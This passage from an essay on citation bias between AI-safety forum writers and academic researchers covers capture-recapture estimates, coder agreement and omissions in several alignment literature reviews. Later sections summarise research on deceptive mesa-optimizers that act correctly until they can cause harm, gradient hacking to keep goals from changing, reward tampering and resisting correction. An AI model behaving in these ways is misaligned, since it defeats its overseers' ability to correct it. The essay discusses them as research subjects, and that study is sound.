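where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of works on both. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a common variant, Chapman's formula, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. Here it gives about 5,750. The two people have found only 680 different works between them, so on either estimate they have missed more than 5,000.

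Medical researchers have used capture-recapture to check literature searches since at least the 1990s. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) described the method in the *BMJ* in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*. In *Using the capture-recapture technique in systematic literature searches*, the same group proposed comparing the diabetes trials found in electronic databases with those found by hand searching. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* tested whether the method's estimate could help reviewers decide when to stop searching four large databases.

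The results from medicine are often reassuring. In a review of ways to measure the quality of trauma care, *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* estimated that the reviewers, who had found 40 articles, had missed 3, with a plausible range of 0 to 6. *Capture recapture method for assessing publication bias* estimated that another search was 87.2% complete, with about five studies missing. Several sources covered the literature these searches drew on, so the search results could overlap a good deal.

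The formula works only if the lists are independent, meaning that a work on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. Lists from forum writers and academics who read different things are not independent. Suppose the field has 1,200 works, made up of 600 forum posts and 600 academic papers. A forum writer lists 360 forum posts and 40 academic papers, while a professor lists 300 academic papers and no forum posts. If the forum writer's 40 papers are a random selection, the professor will have half of them, so the lists will share 20 works. The formula then gives 6,000 works, five times the true number.

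Applying the formula to each community separately removes part of the error. For academic papers, the lists have 40 and 300 works and share 20, so the formula gives 40 × 300 / 20 = 600, which is correct. But the professor listed no forum posts, so the formula cannot estimate how many exist. The critic would need a list from another person who searched the forum.

The estimate will be too low if both lists favour famous papers. The 40 academic papers that a forum writer knows are unlikely to be a random selection, because the best-known papers are the most likely to reach outsiders. If the professor's list contained 36 of them instead of 20, the estimate for academic papers would fall from 600 to about 333. Separation between the communities has the opposite effect, and the overlap alone is not enough to tell which effect is stronger.

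To calculate the baseline, a critic who knows that the field has 1,200 works still needs to know how many came from the forum.

### Deciding which community a work belongs to

Some works belong to both communities. Kirchner and colleagues put their full manuscript on arXiv and an abbreviated version, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, on the forum. A reviewer might cite either version of the same research.

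Suppose a forum writer's review cites 60 works that appear only on the forum, 20 that appear only in academic venues and 20 that appear in both. The wider field has 450 forum-only works, 450 academic-only works and 100 that appear in both. How much the review seems to favour the forum depends on how the critic counts the shared works.

| Rule for works in both places | Forum share of references | Forum baseline | Odds ratio |
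|---|---|---|---|
| Count as forum | 80% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Count as academic | 60% | 45% | 1.8 |
| Leave out | 75% | 50% | 3.0 |

Using different rules for the references and the baseline is worse. A critic who counted shared works as forum posts in the review but as academic papers in the baseline would get an odds ratio of 4.9. This could easily happen by accident, for example if the critic sorted the references by hand but took the baseline from arXiv.

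Authors are harder to sort than works. A review that cites many NeurIPS papers by forum regulars will look broad if the critic sorts citations by venue and narrow if the critic sorts them by author. Recording both venue and author is safer, as is deciding in advance how to classify a paper with one forum regular among eight authors.

Prolific authors are the hardest to classify. Roytburg and Miller classified people as safety authors, ethics authors or mixed according to the keywords in their papers. They labelled 18.3% of all 20,690 authors as mixed, but 51.0% of those with at least two papers. Some of these people probably do work in both fields, but each extra paper is also another chance to use a keyword from the other field, so the label partly depends on how much someone has published.

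The critic should have a second person code at least some of the works independently. Researchers usually report the result as Cohen's kappa, which compares the coders' agreement with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Kappa has the same form as the homophily index. A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

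Coders can disagree about whether a paper belongs to the field. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey of alignment research that deals with social questions, three annotators read 790 titles and abstracts and judged 497 to be about alignment. Their kappa on this question, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, rose by 0.25 after the first round, so it cannot have started above 0.75. Practice and clearer instructions can improve agreement within a team, but another team might still judge different papers to be about alignment.

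Published kappas also need checking. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 for two people who agreed on 111 of 120 decisions about which papers to keep. But 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so the reported figure appears to be the plain rate of agreement. If both people had kept half the papers, kappa would be 0.85, which is still high.

### What studies of AI safety have measured

Recent studies have measured a related divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. The best-known figure comes from Roytburg and Miller, who found that 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed within one camp. They tested this figure against null models, which are randomised versions of the network that show what share to expect if researchers had no preference for their own camp.

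One null model kept every link between co-authors and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other kept each author's number of links but rewired them at random, to check whether a few very well-connected people had produced the pattern. Running each model 1,000 times showed that chance would produce such a high figure less than 1% of the time.

Comparing a result with a null model can show that a striking number is ordinary. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors were involved in 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two camps. Shuffling the camp labels only lowered the figure to 52.9%. Most of this apparent dependence on a tiny elite therefore comes from the shape of the network, and would exist however the camps were divided.

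The published percentages also imply that the camps had similar numbers of links. About 51% of links would then stay within a camp by chance, and the homophily index is about 0.66.

That is probably too high, because the authors' labels are based partly on their joint papers. Someone whose papers contain only safety keywords cannot have written a paper with someone whose papers contain only ethics keywords, since a joint paper would give both people the same keywords. Every link between the camps must therefore involve someone with a mixed record whom the calculation placed on one side. More generally, each joint paper makes its authors' labels more alike. Shuffling the labels removes this effect along with any real preference, so the test cannot separate the two. A better test would label each pair of authors using only the papers they wrote without each other.

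The distances between authors also suggest that the two camps are less clearly divided. Five or fewer links connected 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors and 16.9% of pairs with one author from each camp. By this measure, ethics authors were slightly closer to safety authors than to one another.

Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints for three reasons. Preprints have not passed peer review, many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice, and there was no practical way to find every relevant one without following the network they wanted to study. These reasons are reasonable for a study of conferences, but the exclusion leaves out people who publish only on forums or as preprints, so the result cannot show how forum writers and academics treat each other.

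The study also counted co-authorships, not citations, although *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes it as finding "citation homophily". The difference matters because people often cite strangers and may cite people they would never want to collaborate with.

The closest recent evidence on citations comes from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers. Unlike Roytburg and Miller, they added preprints from 35 safety labs and researchers, because new safety work often appears without traditional peer review. They then used a language model to check whether each paper referred to the other field, and found no such reference in 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers.

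Recording only whether a paper refers to the other field is a weak measure of skew. A safety paper counts as referring to ethics even if only one of its 50 references is to ethics research. The 40% of safety papers that did refer to ethics could therefore cite almost as little ethics research as the rest. Most of those references were superficial. When the model also scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas, it placed 95.4% of all papers in a category called disengagement.

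Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked these scores by coding 272 papers themselves. Their initial agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. Where they disagreed, they read the model's reasoning and changed their own answer if they found the reasoning justified, which helped raise the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The initial figures are a better guide to how well two independent readers would agree, because the later ones include answers changed after seeing the model's reasoning.

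### Comparing reviews without a baseline

A critic who cannot defend a single baseline can still work out what share of the relevant literature the author's community must have produced for the review to be balanced. If 80% of a forum writer's references are forum posts, that share is 80%. A reader who thinks the true share is between 40% and 60% can conclude that the writer favoured the forum.

A critic who compares two reviews of the same subject doesn't need to know the baseline. Suppose forum posts make up 80% of the references in a forum writer's review and 20% of those in a professor's. The odds are 4 for the forum writer and 0.25 for the professor, a ratio of 16. To get each reviewer's odds ratio, the critic would divide both odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forum's true share. This term cancels in the comparison, so the ratio is 16 whatever *p* is. Joyce and colleagues compared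 US and UK reviewers in much the same way.

A gap of 16 means that the two reviewers cannot both be balanced, but it does not show who is further off. If forum writers produced half the literature, each reviewer favoured their own side by a factor of 4. If they produced 80%, the forum writer was balanced and the professor was responsible for the whole gap. If they produced 20%, the professor was balanced and the forum writer was responsible. The comparison is also fair only if both reviews had the same scope and were written at about the same time. A professor who announced a survey of peer-reviewed work will cite few forum posts because of that scope, not because of a blind spot.

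## Forum-centred reviews that leave out academic machine learning

From 2016 to 2021, Larks wrote an annual survey to tell donors who had ignored the field all year enough to decide where to give. By 2021 there was so much scattered information to collect that Larks ended the review with an appeal for a research assistant.

The 2021 edition covers December 2020 to November 2021 and takes one organisation at a time. A typical entry describes the organisation, discusses several of its research papers in a paragraph each, and then gives its past spending, its planned spending and how long its money would last. Larks wanted to compare research output with budgets, much as a securities analyst compares companies. This method requires a budget, so a professor with three doctoral students does not fit easily into the review, however relevant their papers are. Larks also gives no rule for deciding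 which organisations get an entry.

Larks had chosen this plan partly to avoid favouritism. Larks warned that donors who fund individuals may give too much to skilled talkers and people they know socially, whereas anyone can check an organisation's published research. But someone still has to choose the organisations. Larks also asked each organisation which other one it would most like to see funded, and warned that the answers might favour well-known and socially central ones. Representatives of 22 organisations saw drafts of the entries. They could correct mistakes about their own organisations, but had little reason to notice a missing paper from a university group that wasn't on the list.

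An exchange in the comments shows how much affiliation mattered to what the reviews included. A reader asked why neither the 2020 nor the 2021 review mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can reason about a world too complex for it to model fully. Larks replied that, on reflection, the theory did seem to be affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had an entry, so perhaps the review should have included it.

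Academic centres did get entries, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Larks says that the review understates CHAI's output far more than any other organisation's. CHAI and its associates published so much that Larks could only sample what looked most interesting, while a small organisation that published one report would have all its work covered. Other university groups appear only as recipients of support. Larks evidently knew of David Krueger's lab at Cambridge, Dylan Hadfield-Menell's at MIT and a robotics safety lab at Princeton, because the entry for a charity that helps such groups names them, but none has an entry for its own research.

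Larks was also sceptical of much of what academic safety researchers study, arguing that self-driving cars risk only local tragedies, which private companies already have good reason to prevent, and that concerns about algorithmic bias are essentially political. Each work in the review has a topic tag, and only one is tagged as robustness. It is about agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. On adversarial examples, the review includes a basic introduction for policymakers and an overview of open problems in machine learning safety.

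Readers can see and dispute these reasons, but they can't do so for work that Larks left out as bad. Larks complains that the field has attracted many weak papers, some of which amount to "just use ML to learn ethics", and that peer review is extremely bad at dealing with them. But Larks disliked conflict and mostly followed the usual practice of ignoring such papers without naming them, so any relevant papers rejected this way are also blind spots.

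### Sorting the 2021 source list

The list of sources at the end of the 2021 review has 118 items, but one journal article appears twice, which leaves 117 works. The table below sorts them by the site each item links to and by whether the work came from an organisation with its own entry in the review. A work counts as coming from such an organisation if Larks discussed it in that entry, if it appeared on the organisation's website, or if Larks's notes and the other works on the list indicate that at least one of its authors worked there.

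| Site that the list links to | Works | From a listed organisation | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, Alignment Forum or EA Forum | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| arXiv | 27 | 26 | 1 |
| A listed organisation's own website | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Any other site | 24 | 23 | 1 |
| Total | 117 | 109 | 8 |

Forum posts make up 18% of the works in the review and arXiv papers 23%, so the review does not look especially forum-centred by site alone. The choice of organisations matters much more, since 93% of the works came from the listed ones. The other eight are six forum posts, a United Nations report and one machine learning paper, in which Liwei Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi, a model trained to make ethical judgements.

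A review arranged by organisation will contain mostly work from those organisations. But Larks also had a section for other research, which was open to work from anywhere, and 12 of its 20 works also had an author from a listed organisation. The other eight are the exceptions above, so outsiders seem to have had a better chance of getting in with a forum post than with an academic paper, although eight works are too few to be sure. Larks apologises in that section for leaving research out, and names only the Alignment Forum as a place with a lot of good work.

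Six university-affiliated centres produced 42 of the 88 works in the organisations' own entries. Many of these are papers on policy, ethics or forecasting, so they don't make up for missing machine learning research. Policy, strategy and forecasting account for 45 of the 108 listed works that have their own paragraph. Larks considered technical work much more valuable than "wordy" pieces but, as a non-expert, found the wordy ones much easier to judge. Some technical papers may therefore be missing because Larks could not assess them.

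The 93% figure also depends on a generous rule: a work counts if one author is from a listed organisation, even if all the others are unconnected academics. If only works in an organisation's own entry count, the share falls to 75%. The source list provides no baseline for judging either figure.

The links also don't reliably show where a work was published. A paper listed with an arXiv link may also have appeared at a conference, and several reports on organisations' websites may also be journal articles. Some entries cover many works. One of the six outside forum posts, by a user called lifelonglearner and the researcher Peter Hase, summarises 70 recent papers on interpretable machine learning, so a reader who followed that link would find far more academic research than the count suggests. Larks called the post "ridiculously comprehensive" and admitted not reading all of it.

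### The academics missing from the 2022 overview

*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* has a similar structure, with a section on each organisation or line of research and the authors' opinion of it. One of the two authors wrote about 85% of the text, mostly during a training programme under John Wentworth, whose own research has a section. The authors say that the length of each summary reflects how much they knew about the work, not its quality or quantity. One commenter pointed out that DeepMind had more than 20 people working on alignment and had worked on it for years, yet its section was if anything less detailed than the one on Team Shard, a small group that had existed for a few months.

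Krueger complained in the comments that the overview's main omission was academic groups such as his own. He called this "a pretty glaring oversight", but said he wasn't that surprised, since the overview was on LessWrong. He named four other academics somewhat connected to the forum community: Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley, Sam Bowman at New York University and Roger Grosse at Toronto. He also named three who were perhaps less connected: Aleksander Madry at MIT, Percy Liang at Stanford and Scott Niekum at the University of Massachusetts.

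One of the authors replied that they had left these groups out because they didn't know much about what most of them were doing or why, not out of malice. They would be happy to add short write-ups if the academics sent them. Another commenter thought this asked too much of the professors, who had already published their work and were probably frustrated to see it left out and then be asked to explain it. The commenter suggested that the authors could start with the professors' Google Scholar pages. The papers might not show how the research related to extreme risks, but the commenter thought people who worked on AI safety should be able to work that out.

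The main author spent about two hours on academic papers and websites, and could summarise the work fairly quickly but found it hard to tell what motivated it. This was a real obstacle because the title said the overview would explain why people were doing their research. Motivation matters much less to someone who wants to know whether a method works. A paper on agents that exploit errors in their scoring could help to prevent reward hacking even if its authors only wanted a better game-playing program. One commenter argued that some research that wasn't motivated by extreme risk is more relevant to it than research that was, so the community should judge work by its technical content.

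Others pointed out that academics have the same trouble with the forums. One described a "mountain" of blog posts that would be just as hard to summarise for academics. Another had heard academics dismiss the forums as an echo chamber that nobody else reads, and suspected that each community blamed the other for failing to explain itself. Forum readers wanted forum-style summaries of academic papers, while academics wanted forum work in journals. A third commenter objected that every academic on Krueger's list had more than 1,000 citations and half had more than 10,000. These citation counts show that the academics had plenty of readers, but not that forum writers read them.

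The authors first added a disclaimer that they were not very familiar with most academic alignment work. The later version also has sections on Krueger, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and Bowman. So four of the five academics with some connection to the community got a section, and none of the three with less connection did. These are only eight people from one commenter's list, but one would expect this pattern when corrections come from forum readers. Krueger could complain because he read the post, whereas an academic who never visits LessWrong would not have known there was anything to correct.

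The new sections also lack detail. The main author is unsure what Hadfield-Menell is currently working on, can only guess why Krueger chose his research directions, and declines to comment on Bowman's research because they don't understand it very well. Counting the academics in the overview would not reveal this. The admissions do show that some of the academic work was missing because the authors did not know it.

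### Academic work under other names

Forum writers who don't know the academic literature may repeat work it already contains. Stephen Casper (2023) argues in *EIS V*, one of a series of forum posts, that this happened in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. He says he often heard people in the safety community advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. He had co-written a survey of interpretability with 21 subsections, and work from that community made up a significant part of only four. This roughly indicates how much someone could miss by reading only forum work, although the subsections are Casper's own and may differ greatly in size.

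His most detailed example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Academic researchers had studied much the same problem under the name "entanglement" since at least 2012, and by 2022 there was enough work for a survey. Chris Olah and colleagues, who were influential in the safety community, described such neurons in 2017 and later called them "polysemantic". They also used the word "superposition", which academics had already applied in 2016 to words with several meanings. Casper believes Olah's team knew the entanglement literature but did not engage with it thoroughly until a paper in 2022.

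The same 2022 line of work included a new component for neural networks that makes neurons in a layer compete with one another, so that each is more likely to represent one thing. Casper objects that such competition was an old idea. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had used a version of it. He makes a similar complaint, which he calls a nitpick, about a method its inventors named "contrast consistent search", which uses a model's internal activity to predict when the model will say something dishonest. He thinks it belongs to an existing family of methods called probing, whose literature they did not discuss.

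Casper's argument about program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs for a given task, is more speculative. Much interpretability research in the safety community tries to work out which small program a part of a network is running, then tests whether the explanation fits. Casper argues that the first step amounts to program synthesis, and that textbooks on the subject explain why it is so hard for large problems. He thinks researchers who knew this field would expect less from hand-made explanations of tiny networks. One commenter thought "reinvention" was far too strong a word, and noted that solving toy problems has often led to theories that help with real ones. Casper replied that such insights might well be valuable, but that he had seen no clear trend towards competitive engineering in six years. The commenter has the better case on reinvention, because two groups can work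 on similar problems without either repeating the other's work, though reading the textbooks would still have been worthwhile.

Authors sometimes fail to cite work they know. In the discussion of *EIS V*, a commenter suggested that the inventors of causal scrubbing, a way to test explanations of a network, had overlooked closely related research on causal abstraction by Geiger, Icard and Potts. One of the inventors replied that they knew this research well and considered their own method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it and hoped to do so in a forthcoming paper. Until then, readers of the forum post on causal scrubbing could not learn from it that the other method existed or why the inventors thought theirs was different.

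Another exchange concerned finite factored sets, a theory by Scott Garrabrant of MIRI about how to infer what causes what. A commenter complained that the forum's knowledge of causality seemed stuck at a 2008 textbook by Judea Pearl, the best-known researcher on the subject. Many academics, the commenter said, were already asking how to study causes without first deciding what the variables are. When challenged to show where academics had anticipated Garrabrant's theory, the commenter said that they hadn't, but that their different approach addressed the same question. Larks's 2021 review had called Garrabrant's paper excellent and presented it as an alternative to Pearl's approach, without mentioning the academic research. A donor who relied on the review could therefore have thought the problem more neglected than it was.

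Some forum readers thought Casper undervalued independent work. One strongly downvoted the post, arguing that reframing and even reinventing ideas can be useful. People who start from different assumptions may notice different things, but researchers lose much of that benefit if they never compare results. Casper said the differing terms had confused and limited him. He also said the entanglement literature had produced useful methods for building networks that are easier to interpret, while the safety community had not.

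More recently, researchers from both communities have written surveys together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several safety organisations, Harvard, MIT and King's College London. They include Casper and Neel Nanda, whom Casper had thanked for comments on *EIS V*. A team like this is more likely than a single author to recognise the same idea under two names. But a mixed author list is only weak evidence that the reference list covers both communities well, because many of these researchers already had ties to one another.

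### What a review for donors or newcomers can leave out

Larks had a sensible reason for ignoring much academic research. Donors want to pay for work that would not happen otherwise, and Larks argues in the 2021 review that safety research is less attractive to fund if companies will produce it anyway while improving their products. A guide for those donors can leave out most research on making self-driving cars recognise pedestrians without claiming that the research is bad.

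This reasoning does not explain the choice of organisations, however. Larks includes entries on OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, while telling readers that individual donors would find it hard to help the first two and that Anthropic probably doesn't need their money. Larks also recommends all three as places to work, and could reasonably add that they were building the systems donors were worried about. But if a review covers research that its readers can't usefully fund, the fact that a university lab isn't looking for donations is not enough reason to leave it out.

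An introduction to extreme risks from AI would be much less useful to newcomers if it tried to cover all of machine learning. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* gives two reasons for leaving out a group: its authors didn't know enough about the group's work to summarise it, or weren't aware that the work aimed to reduce extreme risk. That aim is a fair criterion for a review of this kind, but the authors could apply it only to groups whose aims they knew.

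Researchers in Krueger's lab had trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the top right. It could still navigate the maze, but it had learned the wrong goal. The overview's main author thought it "incredibly good" to be able to observe this kind of failure. The work was clearly relevant by the overview's standard, but it was missing from the first version until Krueger complained.

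## Academic surveys that leave out forum-based conceptual work

Academic reviewers can miss forum work even when they don't rely on memory, because their search rules may not reach it. *AI Safety for Everyone*, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, covers no forum posts. The review has two authors, a written search procedure and stated exclusion criteria, so the omission results from its rules rather than from one person's reading habits.

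### How the reviewers arrived at 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to know which risks AI safety researchers study at each stage of a system's life, and what remedies they propose. They searched titles, abstracts and authors' keywords in the scholarly databases Web of Science and Scopus, finishing on 1 November 2023. A paper had to contain a term for AI, such as "machine learning" or "AGI", and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". It also needed a word connected with designing, deploying, operating or retiring a system, but that list included "model", "data" and "system", so this requirement probably excluded few papers.

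The reviewers found 2,666 papers in the databases and another 117 by snowballing from 11 seed papers they considered highly influential. The seeds included the well-known 2016 preprint *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a survey of machine unlearning (making a trained model forget some of its data). Paul Christiano, one of the Alignment Forum's most prolific authors, co-wrote another seed, on having AI systems debate each other, so the starting point was not wholly outside the forum community.

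The reviewers screened titles and abstracts first, then full texts. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, that did not cite a need for safe AI as part of their motivation, or that applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data that makes a classifier less accurate. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which includes research on interpreting models, and the third with misspecified systems. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", covered agents that tamper with their own reward, rewrite themselves or resist correction. It also included the few papers that directly discuss existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The most common kind of contribution was an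 algorithm tested on data.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that this breadth challenges the view of AI safety as mainly an effort to prevent existential risk. They would rather treat AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine. They worry that the narrower view keeps out researchers who care about safety but doubt predictions of catastrophe.

The reviewers state that forums are outside their scope, so the missing posts are a scope limit rather than a blind spot. They concede that a truly comprehensive analysis would include the forums, which they call central platforms for certain communities. But excluding forums also limits what they can conclude about the field.

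### From the sample to the whole field

Some of these surveys' conclusions hold even though the surveys leave out forum posts, because examples are enough to support them. For instance, hundreds of papers on robustness, monitoring and safe exploration show that a great deal of safety research concerns present systems.

Claims about proportions depend much more on the sample. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article for readers interested in technology policy, Kasirzadeh (2025) reports that "only a very small fraction" of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction risk. To extend this to the whole field, a reader would need to know how much of the field's work is on the forums and how much of that work concerns extinction. If *a* is the share of academic works on extinction risk, *b* is the share of forum works on it, and *f* is the forums' share of all the works, then

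overall share = (1 − *f*)*a* + *f* *b*.

Suppose *a* is 3%. This figure and the two values of *b* below are invented, but the forum shares come from Kirchner and colleagues' data, which gave baselines of 29% with the arXiv papers they had first missed and 75% without them.

| Forums' share of the field | Overall share if 60% of forum works concern extinction | Overall share if 90% do |
|---|---|---|
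| 10% | 9% | 12% |
| 29% | 20% | 28% |
| 75% | 46% | 68% |

Extinction risk remains a minority subject in five of the six cases, so the reviewers' main conclusion is fairly safe. If 60% of forum work concerned extinction risk, the forums would need to have produced more than 82% of the field's work to make it a majority subject. If 90% did, they would need to have produced more than 54%. But in every case, extinction risk's share of the whole field is at least 2.9 times its share of academic work, so "a very small fraction" describes the sample much better than the field.

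The forums' true share of safety research depends on which academic papers count, and the search terms partly determined this. Statisticians call a method "robust" when it tolerates bad data, whether or not anyone's safety is at stake. One paper that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite as an example of safety algorithms is about classifying uncertain data with a simple type of neural network. They required papers to have a safety motive, which should have excluded those only about accuracy, but noise and outliers still formed the largest category. Counting only research on preventing catastrophe would exclude many of these papers and raise the forums' share, both in this review and in Juric and colleagues' count.

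Some people do use "AI safety" more narrowly. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) cites a 2022 overview by Sam Bowman, who used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably while acknowledging that others might not. The paper still argues that the best conception of AI safety draws no sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and others. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recommend something similar, but the paper's argument is about how best to define the field, so it doesn't depend on how many papers of each kind a database contains.

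Counting only explicit discussion of existential risk also understates how much research is motivated by it. Someone may study how to keep an agent correctable because they fear extinction, yet never mention extinction in the paper. The review's short passage on existential risk cites three works, from 2012, 2013 and 2015, all by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A reader would learn little from it about the arguments that forum writers have developed since.

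A larger sample would not solve these problems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh believe that bias in how they assigned keywords had a minimal effect because they had so many papers. A large sample reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of mistakes made the same way each time. Ten times as many papers from the same two databases would also still include no forum posts.

Summaries of the review can also easily omit its warning about forums. Kasirzadeh's policy article lists the kinds of conferences and journals in the sample and accurately refers to "published research", but it doesn't mention the forums. It also describes all 383 papers as peer-reviewed, while the review describes them as "primarily" peer-reviewed. A policymaker who read only the article would have no reason to suspect that a whole community's writing was missing, and could easily overlook that the search ended almost three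 years ago, before much of today's research on language models.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) uses the review more cautiously. It cites the review on the widespread practice of uploading papers to arXiv without peer review, which makes a representative sample hard to collect, and does not claim that its own sample is complete.

### Three routes to omission

An academic review can leave out a forum idea because the databases don't index the forum, because the idea's author used different words from the search, or because the reviewer considers forum posts unfit to cite. The reference list looks the same in each case. A reviewer could search another site, add search terms or change an inclusion rule, but fixing one problem might not fix the other two.

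The choice of databases alone excluded forum posts from Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. It searched Web of Science and Scopus, which cover journals, conference proceedings and books. A LessWrong post called "Robust machine learning for safe AI systems" would match the search terms but not appear in the results, so a second screener would not have seen it either.

Snowballing, or following the citations in papers already found, can reach works outside the databases. In a typical attempt, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* began with 128 papers from its search, inspected another 75 from their bibliographies and included 44 of them. The review stopped after one round to keep the project manageable, so snowballing could have turned up a forum post only if one of the original academic papers had cited it.

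A low opinion of forum posts is a less likely explanation for the omission in *AI Safety for Everyone*. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't call forum research poor, and they suggest that future reviewers include substantive work from forums. They do credit peer review with ensuring quality and rigour, so their choice of databases reflects a general view about venues. But their 179 references include a Wikipedia article, a *New York Times* article and two posts on the blogging site Medium. They developed their eight types of risk from categories in one of the Medium posts, by DeepMind's safety team.

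The reviewers evidently thought a blog post could be good enough to help organise the whole review. Yet none of the 179 references is a post on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum. The list is also too short to include all 383 papers in the sample, so an outsider cannot use it to check the full selection. The reviewers promised to release the selected papers separately.

### One theorem in two vocabularies

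Different wording can make a forum writer's research hard to find even when a journal publishes it, as with *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The paper describes an AI system that learns by copying a person, called the demonstrator. The system cannot start again after a mistake, so it has to avoid serious errors while it is still learning.

The system keeps a set of plausible models of how the demonstrator behaves. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models gives it, and the rest of the time it asks the demonstrator what to do. Suppose one model gives the demonstrator a 70% chance of turning left and a 30% chance of turning right, while another gives 40% and 60%. The system turns left 40% of the time, turns right 30% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 30%. As it sees more of the demonstrator's choices, the models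 that remain plausible agree more closely and it asks less often.

Cohen and colleagues prove that an event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. The proof assumes that one of the system's models describes the demonstrator correctly, an assumption they admit is unrealistic in many settings.

Cohen also presented the result on the Alignment Forum, in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), where he described it as a limit on what "mesa-optimizers" could accomplish. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, and refers to a trained model that searches for ways to reach a goal, which may not be the goal its designers wanted. One of the imitator's models might be a mesa-optimizer that predicts the demonstrator perfectly until it has a chance to cause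 harm, and then gives a false prediction. If the imitator asks for help whenever its plausible models disagree, the false prediction does much less damage.

In the post, Cohen quotes the paper's abstract and identifies the sentence containing the limit on mesa-optimisers. That sentence refers only to an "event". Larks noticed the difference in the 2021 review for donors, complaining that the paper never includes the string "mesa" and that this makes its significance much harder to understand. The 2022 journal version doesn't include it either.

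Larks wondered whether peer reviewers were to blame, but gave no evidence. A more innocent explanation is that the proof doesn't need the idea of a mesa-optimiser, because the theorem limits the damage from a wrong model whatever made it wrong. A specialist in imitation learning can follow the paper without knowing anything about the forum, and may find it more convincing for that reason.

The wording still makes the paper hard to find. It appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's database search would have missed it because the title, abstract and keywords contain none of the required terms for AI. They refer instead to "imitation learning" and "active learning". The search also required a safety term, and "safe" appears only in the last sentence of the abstract. The version of the abstract in the forum post lacks that sentence, so it would have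 failed both requirements. A forum reader who searched a journal database for "mesa-optimization" would also have missed the paper.

Even a reviewer who found the paper might classify it differently than its forum readers would. The paper mentions existential risk only in the name of one funder, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The forum post is tagged "AI Risk" and "Mesa-Optimization".

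In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described a difficult case that the journal paper leaves out. The system has many wrong models, each of which predicts correctly except on one occasion, when it would cause a catastrophe. The system can't tell in advance which occasion is dangerous, so it may have to ask for help every time. If the correct model starts with a tiny probability, the number of requests could be enormous. Cohen agreed that his guarantee was no better than this, but thought the case "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world.

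In the journal version, Cohen and colleagues discuss nearly the same case, where many models almost agree with the correct one and each goes wrong at a different moment. They call the resulting slow learning a weakness and suggest that a long initial period of watching the demonstrator would usually help. The journal version therefore covers the mathematical problem, but the forum discussion also explains why someone might expect it to arise, since models trying to cause harm would have a reason to choose when they go wrong.

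A later paper describes the same worry in a third way. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. Their abstract refers to arguments about a "subroutine" within an imitation learner. That term is plainer than "mesa-optimizer", but a reviewer would need to understand the subject already to search for it.

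### Where surveys find ideas that began outside journals

An academic review that excludes forum posts can still cover the community's ideas if somebody wrote them up as papers. For example, researchers connected with MIRI introduced corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, in a 2015 workshop paper. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list that paper as one of two representative works on undesirable behaviour, which they chose by number of citations. They also cite the original 2019 preprint on mesa-optimisation.

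Gradient hacking is when a trained model influences its own further training, perhaps to stop its goals from changing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites an October 2019 LessWrong post for the term and, in a note, calls the post the "canonical coinage". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do not mention the idea or cite either the post or a later paper on it.

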